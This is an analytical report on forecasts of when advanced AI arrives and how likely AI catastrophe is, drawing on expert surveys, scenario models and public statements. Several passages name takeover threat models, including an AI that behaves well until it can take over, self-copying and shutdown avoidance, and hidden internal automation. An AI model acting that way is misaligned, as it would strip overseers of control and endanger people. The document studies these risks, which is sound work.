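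Data from inside AI companies suggest that this difference is large. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own AI use. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam's evidence is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a one-month horizon can replace an employee for a month. It is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because staff may delegate only the tasks they can check quickly.

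AI models also scored low on GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November. It has tasks from 11 fields and a time limit of eight hours. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters blocked some of the work in cybersecurity and biology, so the scores partly reflect refusals.

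METR tried to fix some of these problems in an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on checkable tasks remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study is part of research, so a model could have a time horizon of a working year on programming tasks and still be unable to replace a researcher.

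### Scenario models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model the step from better coding to automated research. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI research speeds up dramatically during 2027. Its forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

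In August 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast when an automated coder would arrive from three trends: time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the group prefers it because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

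The result depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. With that uplift and the same doubling time, the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in April, and their answers imply a doubling time of about three and a half months after correcting for one unusually strong model. If those figures are used from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2027.

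All three trends gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the parameters for every trend. The group acknowledges that it may have favoured values that fit its existing views, although members mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. They also adjust the results by judgement. For example, Brendan Halstead considered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 overconfident and lowered it to 60%, partly to allow for limitations that nobody has thought of yet.

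The group also checks *AI 2027*'s predictions against events. In August it judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some predictions had missed, including one that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group saw no sign of. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year earlier than the simple uplift model gives with Kokotajlo's own estimates.

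### The November revisions

Three months later the group changed its mind about the pace of progress. After four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling.

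In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 2^0.8 and which it reckons is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and their co-authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

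The new forecast depends on a very uncertain number. By the same conversion, METR's low figure of 1.3 would mean an AI speed-up of only about 1.2, and its high figure of 3 would mean 2.4. Outsiders also can't check how METR reached its estimate, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this evidence proprietary. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

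According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes METR's analysis of what might stop the acceleration. That analysis would have been the best evidence on whether the acceleration can sustain itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Thezvi's reading of the evidence seems better than the AI Futures Project's. METR's finding makes 2027 considerably more plausible, but the Project published its new forecast five days after the report and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

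### Surveys of experts

Surveys reach many more people than the small groups that build models. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will have a given chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it will be feasible by a given year (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). It then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. It asks respondents to consider when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them, and to assume that science continues without serious disruption.

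The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has moved earlier in every survey round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the most recent one. AI Impacts published the most recent survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before nearly all of the models behind the current argument existed. Invitations went to 19,874 people who had published papers at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, and about 10% replied.

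Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their combined answer was 2098, 56 years after their date for HLMI. These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though wording and definitions may explain part of it. Neither date should therefore carry much weight on its own.

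The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much more recent answers, from April and May 2026. Its demanding test for AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

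News reports that give 2050 as the median arrival date for AGI often omit the assumption that it will arrive before 2100. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, its chance of arriving by 2050 is about 40%, so the median without the assumption is later than 2050. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

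The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct how it reported an earlier result in *Introducing LEAP*, which first presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panel had instead predicted that 23% of its members would say a rapid scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could have given that answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

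### Public forecasting

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets anyone submit a probability distribution over dates and revise it as news arrives, then combines the submissions into a community forecast. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the first general AI system (about 1,900). The later milestone is harder partly because the system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

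These forecasts are revised often, which is their main advantage over a survey that takes 21 months to publish. But the forecasters are self-selected, and a good record on questions about the next year doesn't show that someone can predict the 2030s. The July medians also came before METR's report on Anthropic.

### Why the dates differ by decades

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Date of answers | Assumption |
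|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | 2042 | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | 2050 | April–May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
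| AI Impacts | Automation of every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted |

AI Impacts asked about two similar milestones, and the answers differ by 56 years. That is the widest gap between similar milestones in the table, and more than twice the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from what forecasters were thinking about when they answered, rather than from different beliefs about AI.

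Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at AI companies. Company researchers have seen unreleased models, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it. AI Impacts probably surveys too few company researchers, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to the opposite bias, since people who choose to study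 AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve.

Forecasters also differ on whether to allow for political intervention. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are earlier than its members would give if they allowed for regulation or a pause. Yet the median expert in another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would delay public use, but the company might keep improving the system internally.

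Some disagreement remains even between people who use the same model and definition. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project attributed part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecast dates for HLMI have moved steadily earlier, from 2061 to 2042, which also suggests underestimation. If forecasters were using their evidence well, new information would move their dates later about as often as earlier. Four surveys with different respondents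 are too few to prove a bias, but the shift is large.

Some specific predictions also look too cautious. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. That ability seems to have arrived early, given how much research AI agents now do inside AI companies.

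Forecasts of very fast progress have failed too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that METR's 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, so those who expected it by August were about six months early. Metaculus medians have also moved later at times, even as models improved rapidly.

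Lifland's forecasts show how quickly a prediction can go from looking right to looking wrong. An older version of his group's model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, in December 2028. He distrusted the model and predicted 2030. In August 2026 he thought his caution had been right. But by November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone, in 2027. That was earlier than the model's date for the coder.

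Accuracy in predicting benchmarks may be weak evidence of who is right about long-run timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups could agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how much work a model with those scores could do. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree about this. Results from real workplaces, such as those Naam collects, are therefore more likely to resolve the disagreement than another year of benchmark scores.

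### From capability to use

AI may be able to do a job years before it is widely used to do it. Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap, and measures it from the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, his figures imply at least a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030, since 25% of 25% is about 6%.

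He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster. But Portfolio reports that experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect generative AI to assist with only 18% of American working hours in 2030. Assisting workers is also much less than replacing them.

How widely AI must spread before it can cause harm depends on the type of harm. A cyberattack needs only one attacker with access to a capable model, and open-weight models have recently matched the cyber skills of the best hosted models within months. An attacker could therefore have such a model while a country's economy is still almost unchanged by AI.

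Loss of control could come even sooner, because companies use their best models internally before they release them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders who date an ability from a product launch may be months late. In METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, one unusually large jump could explain the results for the public models, according to thezvi, and the faster trend became clear only when unreleased models were included.

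Gradual disempowerment would take much longer, because it depends on firms, courts and armies reorganising their work around AI. Two people who expect AGI in 2030 could reasonably disagree by twenty years about when citizens would lose their bargaining power, perhaps because they disagree more about employers and governments than about AI.

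## Forecasting the probability of catastrophe over time

To estimate how dangerous the years around the arrival of AGI would be, forecasters need the chance of a catastrophe in each period and a way to combine those chances. An arrival date alone is not enough to estimate this danger.

### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative probability, P, is the chance that it happens at least once before a given date:

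P = 1 − e^(−H)

Here H is the hazard rate summed over the whole period. If the hazard rate is 1% a month, H is 0.12 after a year and P is about 11%. P is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month. After ten years at the same rate, H is 1.2 and P is about 70%.

Very different patterns of annual risk can produce the same cumulative probability of catastrophe. A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years could mean a risk of about 1% a year throughout, or about 5% a year for two dangerous years and none in the other eight. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would probably favour the second pattern. Cumulative probability can't fall as the period gets longer, so a forecaster who gives a higher figure for 2100 than for 2050 may still think the world will become safer each year.

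### Smaller disasters

In a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

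Multiplying these figures puts the median expert's probability of a major harm event at roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. A constant hazard of about 4% a year, starting in mid-2026, fits the answers almost exactly. It gives a cumulative probability of 16% near the end of 2030, 31% in late 2035 and 62% at the end of 2050. Half of the probability falls in the first nine or so of the 24 years, but this need not mean that experts expect the danger to peak soon, because the first event in a series tends to come early even if the hazard never changes.

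A flat hazard is a surprising forecast because AI will probably be far more capable and more widely used in 2045 than in 2027. The experts may expect safeguards to improve as fast as the danger grows, or they may have answered the questions without checking their answers against each other.

A major harm event could also involve as few as fifty deaths, fewer than in the crash of a full airliner. Forecasters named transport accidents among the causes, though less often than infrastructure errors, cyberattacks and military systems. The 62% is therefore mostly a forecast of accidents and attacks from which a country would recover.

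### Deaths on a global scale

The Institute asked for forecasts of the probability of a global catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probabilities.

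| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each probability P can be converted to a cumulative hazard, H = −ln(1 − P). In the rapid case, H is 0.010 by 2030, 0.051 by 2050 and 0.105 by 2100, so the hazard averages about 0.2% a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.1% a year from 2050 to 2100. In the slow case, it averages about 0.05% a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.02% a year afterwards.

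Taken literally, these hazards imply that a world with very capable AI would become about half as dangerous after surviving until 2050. The forecasters' written reasons make this plausible, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for such a response.

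But the hazards come from medians, and the difference between two medians can misrepresent what the individual forecasters think. Suppose three experts give these probabilities:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Expert B | 5% | 6% | 1 point |
| Expert C | 9% | 10% | 1 point |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 1 point |

Two of the three experts expect the risk to grow by one percentage point after 2050 and the third expects eleven, although the medians, which are the same as in the Institute's rapid case, seem to imply five. People also tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, which limits the precision of any hazard calculated from their answers. The decline in the hazard after 2050 is therefore a reasonable guess about what the panel believes, but the exact rates are not reliable.

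The Institute avoided this problem in one calculation by dividing each forecaster's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause, and then taking the median of these ratios. The median expert attributed to AI about 67% of the total risk by 2100 in the rapid case and roughly 30% in the slow case. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial. Part of this dispute is about classification, because one forecaster might count an engineered pandemic as an AI catastrophe and another might count it as a biological one.

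Neither scenario's estimate is an overall probability. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, every ten percentage points of probability moved from slow to rapid would add about 0.4 points to the risk by 2050, and treating the two as equally likely would give a risk of 3%. But progress could also fall in between, and the panel's forecast of how its members will describe 2030 can't be used as the probability of each scenario.

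### The Delphi study's higher figures

Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher numbers in their Delphi study. They collected ratings from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and the researchers averaged the points that the panel gave to the catastrophic level. In the scenario where companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, this average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks over the five years to late 2030.

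| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves, whether because of misuse, misalignment or accident. The 95% interval for the panel's average estimate of this risk runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. A different group of similar experts would probably have given an average within that interval, but the true risk could lie outside it.

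The 21.5% figure is more than 20 times the 1% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for 2030 even when assuming rapid progress. Much of the gap is because the 21.5% figure uses a lower threshold of harm.

Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Institute reports medians. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the median is 5% but the mean is 20%. A few very worried experts can have a large effect on the mean in Saeri and colleagues' survey, where experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Both statistics are valid, since the mean gives weight to a minority who may be right and the median gives the middle estimate.

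The selection of experts probably raised the figures too. Some volunteered through a public form, and everyone rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Someone who has spent years studying a danger may know more about it, but may also have chosen to study it because it seemed alarming. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both this bias and earlier findings that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

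The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe also includes intangible harm, which has no equivalent in the Institute's forecasts. The panel gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm. This category covers errors and falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, and many raters probably had a loss of public trust in mind rather than a million deaths.

Finally, the 21.5% assumes that nobody introduces further safeguards. The Institute's rapid scenario fixes the pace of AI progress but lets forecasters assume whatever government response they think likely, so the 12% for pragmatic mitigations is arguably the fairer comparison.

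The two surveys' estimates are much closer when the thresholds are similar. The Institute's definition of a major harm event also includes $100 billion in damage, and the experts' forecasts imply a roughly 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The estimates agree only partly, because the Delphi study sets a much higher threshold for deaths and its 21.5% is for one of 24 risks.

Adding the 24 figures together would not give the overall probability of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and one disaster could make others more likely. For example, an AI-assisted biological attack would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the figures all described the same disasters, it could be as low as the largest figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for an overall probability,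 and they warn readers not to infer one.

### Recoverable disasters in both studies

News coverage has made the catastrophes in the Delphi forecasts sound deadlier than the experts' definition requires. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". The full definition, which the article gives further down, also includes a disaster that kills nobody but costs $100 billion.

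The world economy produces about $100 billion every eight hours, so it could absorb such a loss within a few years. Both the Delphi study and the Institute's question about major harm events therefore include clearly recoverable disasters, and respondents were not asked in either case how many would be permanent.

The Institute's question about global catastrophe excludes smaller disasters, but it still doesn't measure the risk of an irreversible one. Up to nine-tenths of humanity could survive an event that counts as a catastrophe, and the Institute didn't ask how likely the survivors would be to rebuild.

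The question also leaves out permanent catastrophes that kill few people, such as a stable world dictatorship or an AI takeover that spared most of the population. The Delphi study's definition of "power centralisation" could include such outcomes, but it also covers an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which a later government could correct through taxation. The true probability of an existential catastrophe could therefore be lower or higher than any figure in these surveys.

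### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held four years before the panel's survey, did ask about extinction. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

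Months of argument did little to close this gap. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute then brought together 22 people from the two sides. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of its end have failed. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous in itself, so they wanted evidence that it would be safe.

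Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, the groups expected the answer to such a question to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one point.

There is no neutral way to combine views this far apart. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically, which gives 1.7%. The two results differ about sixfold, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell how much it depends on the method.

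By 2025, some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved, and the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept the experts' view of extinction risk, because someone could have expected the medal and still thought such a system would be easy to control.

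The forecasts from that period were also lower than those of 2026. Saeri and colleagues report that earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The median expert's estimate of 0.08% under slow progress is within that range, and the estimate of 1% under rapid progress is about three times its upper end.

### Statements by individuals

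Several prominent people in AI gave their own estimates in 2026, and journalists often repeat these without saying which event the estimates refer to or what assumptions they depend on.

| Person | Original statement | Event | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Post on X, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | BBC *Newsnight*, 9 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within about ten years |
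| Dario Amodei | CNN interview, September 2026 | AI development goes badly wrong | "Very low" or much higher | Depends on the path people choose |
| Paul Christiano | Hinton Lectures, November 2026 | AI takeover | About 50% | If companies build AI as fast as they can |

Hubinger leads research on alignment science at Anthropic. He posted his estimate the day after Jacob Coxon resigned and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he was giving his personal view and considers the risk from today's models low. His figure therefore depends on much more capable systems arriving within the decade. It is also far above the panel's, since the rates calculated above for rapid progress give about a 2% chance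 that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2036, and Hubinger gave at least five times that probability to AI killing everyone.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, was responding to Hubinger's number. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked him whether the chance was greater than 10%. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed reasonable. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. The two men shouldn't count as independent sources for 10%, because Hinton might have found 5% or 20% equally reasonable if Derbyshire had suggested it.

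He later told NDTV that the risk was 10% to 20%, this time for catastrophic harm, and called the figure a gut feeling. His timeline has shortened from 30–50 years to 10–20, and now to perhaps 10 or less, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026).

Amodei declined to give a probability of catastrophe, telling CNN that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice when it depends on what companies and governments do (International Business Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*). In NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he says he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express himself.

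His objection makes sense for people who can influence the outcome, since they need to know how much each choice would change the risk. But people who can't influence it still have reason to want an overall figure. If the risk is 1% on a good path and 25% on a bad one, and the world has a 60% chance of taking the good path, the overall risk is 10.6%. Amodei could therefore accept Hubinger's estimate without contradicting what he said on CNN, although he has not done so.

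Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In an April 2023 podcast, he gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). He also suggested up to a 50% chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In September 2026, after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gave no number. Raj quotes this statement in full in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

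His most recent figure comes from a series of lectures in Toronto, the text of which is in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he expects the real chance to be lower because they won't. By takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events on Earth as people do now, which might involve many deaths but need not. He thinks the risk is high within three years and remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies.

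His 2023 estimate of 10–20% was for a takeover with mass death, while his 2026 estimate of 50% is for any takeover under the fastest development, so the two figures don't show that his estimate rose. The condition on the later figure is easy to omit. In his introduction to the lectures, Rob Wiblin first gives the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant further precautions, but by the end of the same sentence he mentions reducing it from 50% without repeating the condition.

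Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for AI to overtake it as the most likely cause for a typical Canadian, the chance of dying in an AI accident would have to be at least about 20%. He didn't give this number himself; it is calculated from his remark. He says every figure is somebody's subjective opinion, with no quantitative model or comparable set of past events behind it.

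Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, considers such estimates unscientific. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes him as saying on *The Ezra Klein Show* in October that a claim doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. He is right that nobody has measured a 10% risk, but his own estimate of a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 is no better supported. Hinton replies in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* that Huang has a large financial interest in rapid progress, which may explain Huang's confidence but doesn't show that he is wrong.

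Huang's estimate is close to the panel's 0.08% by 2030 for slow progress, although he states it as a certainty. It also covers a shorter period than Hinton's. Someone who expected dangerous systems to arrive between 2030 and 2036 could consistently think extinction almost impossible by the first date and a serious risk by the second. The AI researcher Gary Marcus holds a more defensible version of the sceptical view. He accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.

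Each of these estimates is good evidence of what an informed person believes, and Hubinger and Amodei also know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. But people who speak publicly about extinction are not a random sample of AI researchers, and the newest estimates came within weeks of one another, during heavy news coverage of the same incidents. Ten such estimates would therefore provide much less information than ten independent ones.

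### Calibration on events that have never happened

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many questions with known answers, and smaller probabilities require more of them. If someone gives 300 independent events a 0.1% chance each and none happens, that is barely enough evidence to reject a true rate of 1%, which would produce no events about 5% of the time. Nobody can run this test on forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there is no set of 300 past AI catastrophes and near-catastrophes to use.

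Extinction is an extreme case because forecasts of it can only be scored if it doesn't happen. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 10%. If people are alive in 2036 to score them, the first will have the better score, even if 10% was the more reasonable estimate.

Years without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but less than people might expect. Suppose annual risks of 1% and 0.1% are considered equally likely. After ten safe years, the probability that the risk is 1% falls only from 50% to about 48%, because a safe decade is very likely at either level of risk. The safe years before 2026 are even weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the systems that worry Hubinger and Christiano didn't exist yet.

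A good record on short-range questions can still show that a forecaster is careful, changes their mind when they should and doesn't exaggerate. Those habits probably help with questions about 2050 too, but nobody has been able to check. In the 2022 tournament, track records couldn't have settled the argument anyway, because the two sides were about equally accurate on the questions whose answers were known.

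Forecasts of smaller events will be easier to test. The panel's median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses to the FBI of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and the actual figure will be known within months of the year's end. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028. The answer to this second question depends heavily on its wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't count the suspension because the models were already on sale.

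Major harm events would be particularly informative. If the hazard is 4% a year and the events are independent, the chance of two or more within five years is less than 2%. Two by 2031 would therefore suggest that the panel had badly underestimated the danger, while none would be in line with its forecast.

It is much less clear how to estimate the probability of a global disaster from a count of small ones. Seismologists can estimate how often very large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Nobody has found a similar pattern in AI accidents. Infrastructure failures might follow one, since a big blackout often starts like a small one. But if an AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, there would be no smaller takeovers to count.

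Forecasters can check whether their own probabilities are consistent. Someone who gives human extinction a 10% chance within ten years must give at least a 10% chance to the death of at least a tenth of humanity in that time. If they also think that only AGI could cause extinction, and that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within the decade, their numbers imply a 40% chance of extinction within the decade if AGI does arrive. If they find 40% implausible, they have to change one of the other two numbers.

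## Deciding before the uncertainty is resolved

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to about 50%, and nobody can check the long-range forecasts before companies and governments have to decide how fast to build AI. These decision-makers can still compare their options by asking how bad the consequences of each would be if it proved a mistake, and whether anyone could reverse them.

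### Option value

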